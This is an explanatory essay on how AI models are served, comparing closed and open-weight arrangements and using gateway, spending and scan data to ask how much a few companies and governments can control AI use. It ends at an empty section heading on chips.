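# Is frontier AI served centrally, and does that make it easier to control?

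## What does it mean to say that AI is served centrally?

Central serving means running an AI model on a company's computers and letting people use it over the internet. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way: the user's phone or laptop sends a question and shows the reply, while a data centre does the computing. Some developers also publish their models as files that anyone can download. These models can run in a hospital's server room or, if small enough, on a phone. Whether a government or a company can stop a given use of AI depends a good deal on which arrangement the user has chosen.

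### From prompt to answer

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output. The largest models have trillions of them. Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for help with a trip and gets an itinerary.

Before that person types anything, the company behind the service has loaded the weights into the memory of accelerators, chips that specialise in this kind of arithmetic. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. When the prompt arrives, software cuts it into tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes two phases of inference, called prefill and decode. During prefill, the model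 processes all the tokens of the prompt in one step and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the rest one at a time. Each step yields a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software picks a token and adds it to the text. The next step starts from that longer text, so each new token depends on all the tokens before it, as an article in ACM Queue explains. An answer of 300 words takes about 400 such steps.

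Every decode step rereads the model's weights from memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them. Operators therefore batch many users' requests, processing them together so that one read serves them all. Users receive the finished text, while the weights stay on the operator's servers.

AI chips are only part of the installation that serves a model. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of energy in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours. The remaining two fifths or so went to ordinary processors and memory, which used 0.06 watt-hours, and to idle machines on standby and overhead such as cooling. If Google turned the installation off, a user's device would still hold some old conversations but could not produce new ones.

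To say that AI is served centrally means that a handful of companies, all easy to identify, can each stop some or all of the service. The service need not run in one building or on one kind of machine. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, according to a company statement quoted by InfoQ (2025). Snowan's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, citing an Anthropic engineering report, notes that customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own API (the interface other programs use to send requests to a hosted model) or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI.

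### Who may copy the weights, and whose machine runs them

Public debate about AI often sorts models into open and closed. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so people can use the model only through a service. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The distinction determines who may copy the weights but not whose computers run the model, and people often confuse the two. For example, the *International AI Safety Report*'s table of release options describes open-weight access as letting users run a model "on their own computers", although the report adds elsewhere that they may use cloud accounts.

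*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component of an AI system available, from access, which covers whatever a person needs in order to use it, starting with hardware. Its example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Anyone could download the model, but loading it at reduced numerical precision took at least eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. These cost about $25,000 each in early 2025, so running the model locally meant spending about $200,000 on chips, plus the cost of servers. A much smaller model, with eight billion weights, could run on a personal computer.

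The release of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, shows how the two questions differ. The Chinese developer Moonshot announced the model and opened a hosted service on 16 July 2026, but published the weights only on 27 July. For those eleven days, Kimi K3 was in practice a closed model. After that, anyone could copy it, but few could run it, because even at half a byte per weight the file would take up 1.4 terabytes, roughly the memory of ten Nvidia H200 GPUs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which gives these dates, concludes that publishing weights gives less access in practice than it appears to. It recommends recording four dates for each model: when the developer announces it, when a hosted service opens, when the weights are published, and when a particular kind of user, such as a small hospital, can actually deploy it.

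A developer decides once whether to publish a model's weights and cannot reverse that decision, whereas users can choose where to run the model each time they make a request. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model may still use a hosted service because it is faster or cheaper, and may return to their own copy if the service refuses a request.

Permission to copy also matters less than it might seem. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but reports alleged such use anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the episode showed licence terms offer little practical security once the weights are public.

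### Four arrangements

Combining the two questions gives four common ways of serving a model. In the table, a host is a company that charges to serve open-weight models, usually ones built by others. A gateway is a service that passes requests on to many models and hosts. "The user" may be a person, or an organisation that runs a model for its staff.

| Arrangement | Who can see the request? | Who can refuse it? | Who can change the model? | Who can withdraw it? |
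|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed model, served by its developer or a cloud partner | The company running the service | The company running the service | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer or the cloud partner; users have no copy to fall back on |
| 2. Open-weight model, served by a host | The host, and any gateway in between | The host or the gateway, though the user can try another | The host, for its own customers | The host can end its own service; copies elsewhere keep working |
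| 3. Open-weight model, run by the user on rented cloud machines | The user; the cloud company normally sees the customer's identity and hardware use, but not the text | The user; the cloud company can close the account | The user | The cloud company can take back its machines; the user can move the file elsewhere |
| 4. Open-weight model, run on the user's own server, computer or phone | The user | The user | The user | Only the user |

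No government appears in the table, because governments act through the parties who do.

The company in charge of a closed model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses each of them over any copy that someone has downloaded.

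A developer that releases a model's weights loses controls over how the model is used, but a host that serves the model to paying customers has most of those controls over its own service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that customers buy a "service object" from a host rather than a model. It defines this object by eight variables: the model version, the provider, the protocol for requests, the amount of text the service will accept, the price, the speed, the reliability and the time of measurement. A host may compress the weights, train them further, add a safety filter or alter the default settings, all under the model's original name. It can therefore impose restrictions that the developer never built in, or leave out ones that the developer recommended.

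Renting a bare machine from a cloud company gives the user much more independence, though not complete control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what the cloud company knows about such a customer. The company has the customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, knows what hardware the customer rents and for how long, and can measure power consumption and network traffic. From this information it can probably tell a large training run from large-scale inference. It normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data, so it cannot tell which model is running. Cloud companies routinely close whole accounts, but Heim and colleagues judged that they could not yet refuse to run a particular model without inspecting the customer's work.

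When users run a model on hardware they own, they don't need even a company to rent them the machines. Solaiman and colleagues count this as both a benefit and a risk. Users can keep the same version of the model for as long as they want without depending on an outside company, but outsiders have little or no means of monitoring what the model does. "Self-hosted" often covers both owned and rented machines, which obscures whether an outside company provides the hardware.

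### The claim under test, and the reply

Older software such as the encryption program PGP, or the file-sharing programs that came after Napster, ran on the owner's computer without anyone's continuing help. Governments could pursue the developers and block the websites, but existing copies kept working. Most AI, the argument goes, is instead a service that somebody has to keep running, and each answer needs chips, electricity and a willing operator at the time the user asks. Because users have no copies, authorities need only reach a control point, meaning a company or facility that can stop, watch or change a use of AI and that a government can compel. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), two Claude models went offline for every customer in June 2026 after a US government directive. They began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc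 (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

The strongest version of the claim covers models with public weights as well as closed ones. An early example is *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for responding to incidents with frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. It argues that most large-scale deployment takes place on cloud companies' clusters, because large deployments need a lot of computing, large models need the memory of many GPUs at once, and data centres offer the cheapest computing. It concludes that those companies could identify the deployer and enforce a shutdown even where the weights are public. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds a possible rule for closed models, under which cloud companies would have to report when the computing used to run a model exceeds, by some margin,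 the computing used to train it. This would be more intrusive than a rule about training runs, since the cloud company would have to learn something about what its customers were doing.

Developers have also found that models give better answers when they compute for longer on each question. If that trend continued, a copy of the weights would be less useful to anyone without the hardware to exploit it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* says the trend could somewhat lower the importance of open-weight models, and could also reduce the need for power-intensive data centres.

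AI computing is highly visible at the sites that train frontier models or serve the general public, but not everywhere that models run, which weakens one familiar argument for the claim. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI computing is a good target for regulation partly because it is so visible, since an AI supercomputer has tens of thousands of chips and can draw dozens of megawatts. Eight GPUs in a cupboard, answering one organisation's requests, have neither that size nor that power draw. The paper also says that the link between computing and impact is less clear-cut for deployment than for training.

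The reply to the claim is that published weights, like PGP, are copies that work on their own. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls their release irreversible. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer has no central point from which to observe use after a download. Safeguards shipped with the weights do not restore control either, because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. Gretzinger takes the comparison furthest in *The Chip, Not the Code*, arguing that distributing weights is file sharing and that inference does not need so much computing power that it must happen in one place. In Gretzinger's view, volunteers in many countries could each run part of a model, or a compressed copy of the whole, and keep it available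 as individual machines dropped out.

That last step assumes that anyone who has a copy can run it. PGP ran on the ordinary computers of its day, but a frontier-sized set of weights needs more than an ordinary computer, and a copy its owner can't run provides little independence. On the other side, the claim assumes that the economics of large models will hold, and they may not. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes both possibilities. Heavy inference may require cloud access, which would give regulators leverage, while distillation (training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs) moves capable models onto local and private hardware.

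Which side is right depends on use, cost and capability. If people who choose open-weight models mostly send their requests to hosts, the published copies still run largely on those companies' machines, and a government can compel the companies. It loses that option if people mostly run the models themselves. The answer also depends on whether data centres are cheaper for a lasting physical reason or only at current prices, and on how far the best model that fits on a user's own hardware trails the frontier. Cutting off access to frontier models achieves little if the user already has an adequate substitute. Even where requests do go through a host, its power to refuse them is useful only to the extent that it can recognise which ones to refuse.

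How much central serving helps a government control a model also depends on the government's goal. If it wants most people to stop using the model, it can compel the few companies that carry most of the traffic to stop serving it. But if it wants to stop one capable and determined group, those companies' share of traffic hardly matters, because the outcome depends on whether the group has a copy of the model and the machines to run it.

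## What share of AI use goes through a few companies?

The share depends heavily on whether one counts customers, tokens or spending. Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway to hundreds of models. In June 2026, about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production. Open-weight models processed 29% of the gateway's tokens that month but accounted for less than 4% of spending, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

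The number of users shows how many people would notice if a service shut down. Tokens roughly measure the work models do, and spending shows whose models customers will pay extra for.

### People

Measured by number of users, a great deal of AI use goes through one company. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said on 2 November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). OpenAI had put the number at 900 million in February. By the end of July it claimed more than a billion active users, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). More than 100 million people, or roughly one user in twelve, now pay for ChatGPT, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report from early December.

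ChatGPT's best-known rivals are hosted services too. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares ChatGPT's growth with that of Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. The five companies' user counts can't be added up to get the total number of AI users, because many people use more than one assistant and some companies report monthly rather than weekly users. But ChatGPT alone has over a billion weekly users, who rely on a service that one company can switch off.

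Someone who asks for one recipe a week and someone who leaves a program running all night each count as one user. Programs now account for much of the volume. AI agents work in a loop in which the model calls a tool, such as a web search or a code test, and uses the result to determine the next step. Each round uses more tokens. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that requests ending in a tool call made up 22.2% of requests on the company's gateway in April 2026 but 58.9% of tokens, up from 31.6% of tokens six months earlier. In April, these requests used about five times as many tokens on average as other requests.

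The number of people who use a service can be a poor guide to how many tokens it handles. OpenRouter, another gateway, has millions of users and handled about 6 trillion tokens a day in mid-June 2026, counting only the ten largest labs, according to *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, an analysis that circulated on Hacker News. To match that volume, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would have to average about 35,000 tokens each per week, or some 26,000 words of prompts and replies.

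### Tokens on three gateways

Gateways can count tokens across many developers' models, which no single developer can do. Three of them, Vercel, OpenRouter and Databricks, have published the shares of use going to open-weight and closed models.

Vercel's data come from more than 200,000 teams, mostly software developers whose applications call AI models. The table's figures for April to July come from Vercel's own reports, the latest of which is *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) and *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

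| Month in 2026 | Open-weight models' share of tokens | Open-weight models' share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | 61% |
| June | 29% | under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |

The share kept rising into the autumn, and on 19 October heise online (2026), a German technology news site, reported that open-weight models had passed 70% of the gateway's tokens. Daily figures can differ from the monthly ones. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives 28.4% for 24 June and a record 62% for 22 August. Vercel also revises its figures for earlier months, which may be why Kitson gives 13% for April while Vercel's own reports give 11%.

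Most of the early growth came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, with about 1% of spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). By July its share of tokens had reached a quarter. Google's fell from 38% in April to 11% in July. Much of the shift was in consumer applications such as personal assistants, whose makers can switch models by changing one line of code.

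Shares like these compare models with each other, so closed models can lose share even as their use grows. On the gateway, their share fell from 71% in June to 64% in July, but total volume grew by 59%, so the volume they processed rose by more than 40% (from 71 to about 102, if June's total is 100).

Traffic remained concentrated among a few developers even as open-weight models became more popular. In April, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI processed 87% of the tokens. In July, the top four developers were Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, with about 78%. DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, had replaced xAI.

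Vercel's method probably understates the open-weight share. In its reports on June and July, Vercel counted only four developers as open-weight: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, all Chinese companies that serve their own models on the gateway. It left out Alibaba's Qwen and the open-weight models of Google and OpenAI, which other companies serve. Vercel calls the count conservative.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz carried out the study. They could see which model handled each request, when, and with how many tokens, but not the text. The study found that open-weight models had reached about a third of the total by late 2025, and that more than half of the use came from outside the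 United States.

By mid-2026 open-weight models had a majority on OpenRouter as well. In the Hacker News analysis, closed models led 60 to 40 in March and trailed 40 to 60 in mid-June. The analysis covers only the ten largest labs and counts each lab as entirely open or entirely closed, so its figures are rough. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, in a post last updated at the end of August, put the open-weight share at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter's rankings attribute to named models. Both sources use the same public rankings, so they aren't independent evidence.

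OpenRouter seems less representative of how people use language models than Aubakirova and colleagues claim. The main attraction of a gateway like OpenRouter is that it makes hundreds of models easy to try and swap, so its users are people who want to do that. A company content with one model has little reason to use a gateway.

Open-weight models have a lower share at Databricks, which serves a different kind of customer, selling data storage and analysis to large organisations. Its Unity Gateway applies a company's rules to its AI traffic and records that traffic. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in early November, in data from more than 10,000 organisations. Citing an analysis by Tunguz, it adds that the share had peaked at about 33% in September and then settled near 31%, while OpenAI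 was cutting its prices steeply.

The 30.9% open-weight share covers only models that Databricks hosts, according to the notes beside its chart. Databricks' *AI governance with Unity Gateway* explains that customers can use these hosted models, which include Claude, GPT and Gemini, or connect their own accounts with outside providers. Customers probably connect outside accounts mainly to reach closed models. If so, the open-weight share of all the gateway's traffic is below 30.9%. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) describes the figure as nearly a third of all enterprise token volume, a broader claim than the chart supports.

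Databricks' figures for individual developers cover yet another pool of traffic. Blake reports that Anthropic had 61.5% of tokens and 70.1% of spending in early November, but these shares count only closed models and include the outside accounts. The closed models' 69.1% share of tokens comes from a different pool of traffic, so multiplying it by 61.5% would not give Anthropic's share of all tokens.

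The same page shows companies trying more providers. In July, 64% of the companies on the gateway had used only one provider's models, and by 2 November only 28% had. But the measure is cumulative, so a company that tried a second provider once, in August, counts as a user of both from then on. The trend is therefore better evidence of experimentation than of how companies divide their work among providers.

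### Money

Spending is much more concentrated than token use because prices differ so much. In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for 14% of the spending. Closed models accounted for the other 44% of tokens and 86% of spending, so a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much on average as one from an open-weight model ((86/44) ÷ (14/56)), a ratio that Vaughan-Nichols also calculates.

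By the same calculation, the ratio fell from at least 9.8 in June to about 6 in July. Spending on open-weight models rose in July because Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 were new and relatively expensive. Customers paid over eleven times as much per token for them as for DeepSeek's models. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for all of the increase in open-weight spending.

The 7.8 figure is an average over whatever mix of models customers used, so it doesn't measure the discount for choosing an open-weight model over an equivalent closed one. Customers tend to send easy, repetitive work to cheap models and difficult work to expensive ones. Costs also vary enormously among closed models. Le Monde Informatique reports that on Databricks' own coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both succeeded 89.1% of the time, but Luna cost 5 cents per task and Opus $1.62.

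Vercel's "spending" is also an estimate, because it values every token at the developer's published price and large customers often negotiate discounts. If Anthropic and OpenAI give bigger discounts than the sellers of cheap open-weight models, closed models' share of actual spending is somewhat lower than in the index.

Customers pay the most for models in work where mistakes do the most harm. In July DeepSeek's models processed nearly a third of the tokens in coding, the gateway's largest category, but Anthropic received more than four fifths of the money spent on coding. In April Anthropic had 71% of the tokens and 87% of the spending in back-office work, where an error can have legal or financial consequences, but 7% of the tokens in consumer applications. Losing access to Anthropic's models would have disrupted some kinds of work on the gateway far more than its share of all tokens,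 about 30%, suggests.

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of enterprise API spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These shares appear to be the source of a figure often cited in arguments about concentration, that three providers have 88% of enterprise API use in the United States. Calling the total a share of use is misleading because Menlo estimated spending.

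The share depends on whether it is measured in spending or tokens. On Vercel's gateway in April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 94% of spending but processed 77% of tokens. Menlo's 88% figure is probably also out of date. By August, all closed models, including those from other companies, took 86% of spending on the gateway. Vercel's customers differ from Menlo's sample, so the comparison shows only the likely direction of change.

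Ramp provides American businesses with payment cards and expense software, so it can see what they buy. Frontier models' share of those businesses' AI use fell from about 53% in early August 2026 to 45% by September, according to Fortune (2026). The average price they paid per million tokens had dropped from $1.15 in March to 68 cents. Ramp classifies models by capability, not by whether anyone can download them, so a business that switches from OpenAI's best model to its cheapest lowers the frontier share but still depends entirely on OpenAI.

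In Ramp's data, 6.1% of the businesses that paid for AI in July were paying a model-serving platform, up from 4.5% in January, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). These platforms offer access to open-weight models, so this figure bears more directly on those models than Ramp's first. The share is low because it counts businesses rather than tokens, and the customers who use open-weight models use a lot of tokens. Vercel's one in eight is lower than its 29% for the same reason.

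Spending on closed models is also concentrated among few customers. The top 1% of spenders supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, according to the September article. If a few hundred of those companies changed supplier, each developer's share of spending and tokens could change a lot, with little change in the number of businesses using its models.

### What the gateways leave out

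Three large kinds of use never reach a gateway, and they bias the open-weight share in different directions.

The most obvious gap in gateway data is the big consumer assistants, because questions typed into ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude go straight to the developer. Gateways do carry some consumer traffic, and personal assistants alone used 40% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in April, but these are applications that other companies have built on a developer's model. Gateway data therefore misses an enormous amount of closed-model use and overstates the share of open-weight models.

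Direct contracts have a similar effect. A business that has settled on one developer can buy from it directly, and heavy users have good reason to, since they can negotiate the price. Open-weight developers also sell direct access, but the biggest contracts are probably with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, given their large share of revenue. Most of the tokens used under those contracts don't appear in Vercel's or OpenRouter's data.

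Leaving out self-hosted use has the opposite effect. It makes the open-weight share too low in every dataset discussed here, because practically all self-hosting involves open-weight models. When a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own server, or a phone runs a small one, no gateway counts the tokens and nobody bills for them. Ramp and Menlo would also miss most of this use, because the user pays for hardware or electricity, not for a model.

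The effect of these omissions on the total depends on how much of the world's AI use passes through gateways. Suppose, for illustration, that Vercel's gateway carried 5% of all tokens. Its 56% open-weight share for August would then be 2.8% of the world's tokens. The other 95% could in principle be all closed or all open-weight, so the true open-weight share could be anywhere from about 3% to 98%. A gateway's share is therefore very weak evidence about the total without an independent estimate for the rest.

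In the United States and most of Europe, consumer assistants and large business contracts account for a very large amount of AI use, and they run overwhelmingly on closed models. Self-hosted use would have to be about as large to offset this. The open-weight share of all tokens there is therefore probably well below the 56% or 70% on Vercel's gateway, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Tunguz, whose figure for OpenRouter is among the highest, also writes that open models "still represent a fraction of overall inference".

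Gateway data is more useful as an early sign of what customers do when they can switch easily. Among Vercel's teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their work to different models. Four fifths of July's tokens went to models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. Customers who switch this easily respond within weeks to a price cut or a new release, and perhaps to a government restriction, which is faster than companies with year-long contracts or people in the habit of opening ChatGPT.

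### Chinese models and users in China

The open-weight models used on these American gateways are now mostly Chinese. All four developers in Vercel's count are Chinese, and so are the three open-weight developers that Databricks names in its charts: Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), DeepSeek and Moonshot. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13% over the year, about the same as open-weight models from everywhere else.

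These numbers measure the use of Chinese models, often by customers abroad. They measure little of the AI use inside China, which goes largely through Chinese companies' own apps and cloud services. Ramp's data covers only American businesses, and Vercel's and Databricks' data covers only their own customers' traffic.

Leaving out the chat apps also biases the figures differently in China. In the United States, it undercounts the use of closed models. But several leading Chinese developers publish their weights and also run popular assistants on the same models, so in China it misses much open-weight use. That use is still hosted, so even if open-weight models had a high share in China, a few companies, all within reach of the Chinese government, could still be running most of the country's AI.

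## Who runs the open-weight models?

Every open-weight token that OpenRouter or Vercel counts comes from a company's servers, so the 56% open-weight share on Vercel's gateway in August 2026 is a share of hosted use. These customers could have downloaded the weights, but they paid someone else to run them. Nobody meters self-hosting, so any estimate of it has to rest on indirect evidence.

### The hosts

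Many developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek, also serve them. Specialist firms such as DeepInfra, Novita and Together run other developers' models and compete on price and speed. The large cloud companies offer open-weight models alongside closed ones. Amazon's service, Bedrock, has become a multi-billion-dollar business, according to Omdia's *Global cloud infrastructure spending rose 29% in Q4 2025*. Much of that revenue presumably comes from Claude, a closed model.

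OpenRouter offers the best public view of how traffic divides among hosts. Aubakirova and colleagues reported that in December 2025 it sent requests to more than 60 companies. Vantage, a company that helps businesses manage cloud costs, lists 103 for 26 August 2026 in its tracker *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), of which 82 had measurable traffic. Vantage takes its token counts from OpenRouter's page for each host, and they include any closed models the host serves.

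| Host | Trillions of tokens on 26 August 2026 | Trillions of tokens on 27 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.88 | 6.16 |
| Tencent | 1.03 | 4.59 |
| DeepInfra | 0.53 | 2.70 |
| Wafer | 0.03 | 1.88 |
| Xiaomi | 1.61 | about 0.6 or less |

On the November date, the first four hosts in the table handled 42% of all tokens on OpenRouter, including those from closed models. But the ranking changes fast. Vantage reports that in one week, Tencent's share fell from about 47% to 12.5%, while DeepSeek's rose from about 3% to 16.7%. Wafer's traffic grew more than sixtyfold in three months. If a government had listed the most important hosts in August, it would have included Xiaomi and left out Wafer.

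The public can't always tell who hosts a model, either. The largest provider entry for 26 August is "Stealth", with 4 trillion tokens, more than a fifth of the day's total. OpenRouter uses that label for developers who test unreleased models under cover names. OpenRouter presumably knows who they are, so a government could find out by asking.

### One model, many services

A customer who leaves one host can often find the same model at another, though it may behave differently there. Li and colleagues argue that customers buy a service rather than a model. Their study uses data from AI Ping, a Chinese service that measures hosts and routes requests among them. The data cover 29 hosts over the last three months of 2025, and 24 of those hosts served at least one DeepSeek model. About nine in ten requests came from inside China.

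For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's price. They differed much more in how quickly they began an answer and how fast they produced the rest, and the developer's own service was not always the fastest. Some hosts also accepted less text per request than others, which can rule them out for customers who need a model to read long contracts.

Software compatibility further limits a customer's choice of host. Li and colleagues tested 18 hosts and found that, on average, 12.2 offered a given model through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, but only 3.6 through one compatible with Anthropic's. Some hosts also reported failed requests as successes, which makes it hard for a customer's program to detect when to retry or switch hosts. So a customer cut off by one of DeepSeek's 24 hosts could turn to 23 others, but may find only a few that work without changes to its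 software.

These differences make it worthwhile to choose a host for each request. In one comparison, about 1.5 million requests to a Qwen model cost 4,577 yuan when AI Ping routed them among hosts, and would have cost 7,355 yuan (61% more) at the official price. In another, routing raised the average speed of a DeepSeek model by about 90%. Several of the study's authors work for the company behind AI Ping, which gives them an interest in showing that routing helps. The study did not test whether the answers were equally good, or whether every host ran the exact weights the developer published.

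The finding about speed has some support from elsewhere. The team behind vLLM, a free program for serving models, reports that the cloud company DigitalOcean used it to serve DeepSeek V3.2 at 230 tokens per second for each user, more than four times what most hosts reported for that model. The team is promoting its own software. Anyone can install vLLM, so a host's advantage over a self-hosting user need not come from secret software.

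### Running the model oneself

Some users rent GPUs and install a model on them. Runpod, a GPU rental company, has more than 500,000 developers and companies on its platform, according to *The AI market looks nothing like the narrative* (Daniels, 2026). Its production logs show that Alibaba's Qwen models have overtaken Meta's Llama there. The logs also show a good deal of image and video generation, so the customer count is a poor measure of how many people run language models on rented GPUs, and it doesn't measure how many tokens they use.

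Download counts are the most cited figure for open-weight models, but they are a poor measure of self-hosting. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing weights, and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the total of a year earlier. Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model's file. An automated test that fetches a small model every hour therefore adds 24 downloads a day, even if nobody reads the output, while a host that fetches a DeepSeek model once and serves it to a million customers adds one.

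The sizes of the downloaded models are more informative than the total. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion weights, many of which can run on a personal computer. Six small Qwen models, the largest with eight billion weights, had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, slightly more than OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek and Xiaomi led the open-weight models in January, with 31% and 27% of tokens, and DeepSeek's main models have hundreds of billions of weights. This is what we would expect if people ran small models themselves and left the large ones to hosts. But automated tests also tend to use small models, so the pattern exaggerates the difference.

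Even people who want to be independent of hosts usually download their models from Hugging Face. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that Nvidia bought Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion in September 2026. The leading maker of AI chips therefore also owns the main source of open-weight models.

Surveys can reach developers whose usage doesn't pass through a gateway. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But only 51% of those who used open models ran them in production, meaning in a product or process that people rely on, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Multiplying the percentages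 shows that slightly more of the developers surveyed had a closed model in production (about 45%) than an open one (about 40%).

These percentages count developers who call a DeepSeek model through OpenRouter as well as those who run one on their own GPU, so they don't measure self-hosting. The difficulties that developers reported are better evidence that many have at least tried to run a model themselves, because a host would take over most of the maintenance and deployment work. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the most common difficulty was the cost of infrastructure or computing (27%), followed by security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the complexity of deployment (23%). Only 17% complained that the models weren't good enough.

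Mozilla and SlashData both attribute the difficulty of self-hosting to a lack of good tools for deploying and maintaining models, rather than to its cost. Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% in small businesses to 73% in large enterprises, while the rate for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large enterprises would do much better with open models than small businesses do. Mozilla adds that developers who had given up on open models complained about cost roughly as often as those who still used them, but complained more often about operations.

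The argument is reasonable but not decisive. Large enterprises often have contracts with cloud companies that make it easy to add a closed model, which alone could produce the same pattern. Mozilla also campaigns for open-source AI, so it has some reason to blame a problem that investment in tools could fix. Under either explanation, a developer who wants to release a product has good reason to let someone else run the model.

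### What internet scans can find

Internet scans detect self-hosted models directly, but only those left open to the public. Ollama is a popular free program for downloading and running open-weight models. It normally accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on, but some common setups make it reachable from the whole internet without a password.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, searched for such servers every day for the year to February 2026 by probing every address in IPv4, the older and still common internet addressing system. They found 13,254 servers on an average day and 16,059 on the last. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses, but more than a quarter of these appeared on only one day, and half appeared on five days or fewer. The yearly total therefore mostly reflects turnover rather than the number of servers running at once.

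Many of these servers were in other companies' data centres. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of the observations, with Alibaba Cloud first at nearly 10%. The model that Xu and colleagues found most often was a 271-megabyte version of SmolLM2 with 135 million weights, which is tiny compared with the models that lead OpenRouter's rankings.

The exposed servers probably do very little of the world's AI work. If all 16,059 had produced 100 tokens per second around the clock, which is a generous assumption, they would have generated about 140 billion tokens a day. DeepInfra alone processed nearly twenty times as many on OpenRouter on 27 November, although that count includes prompts as well as output.

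A scan misses any server behind a firewall or a home router, where a careful hospital or an ordinary hobbyist would keep one, so it can't provide even a rough total for self-hosting. It can also count servers that run no model. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) note in *OllamaDrama* that Ollama can forward requests to models in the cloud, so an installed copy doesn't prove that the computing is local. They also ran four decoys that imitated Ollama to study attackers, and a scanner could easily have mistaken these for real servers.

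Models that run on phones and laptops are even harder to count, because they need no connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. Apple and Google also build small language models into their devices. These models run on the user's device, but the companies don't publish the weights, so a count of open-weight downloads would miss them. The manufacturer can still replace the model in a software update.

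### Whose chips?

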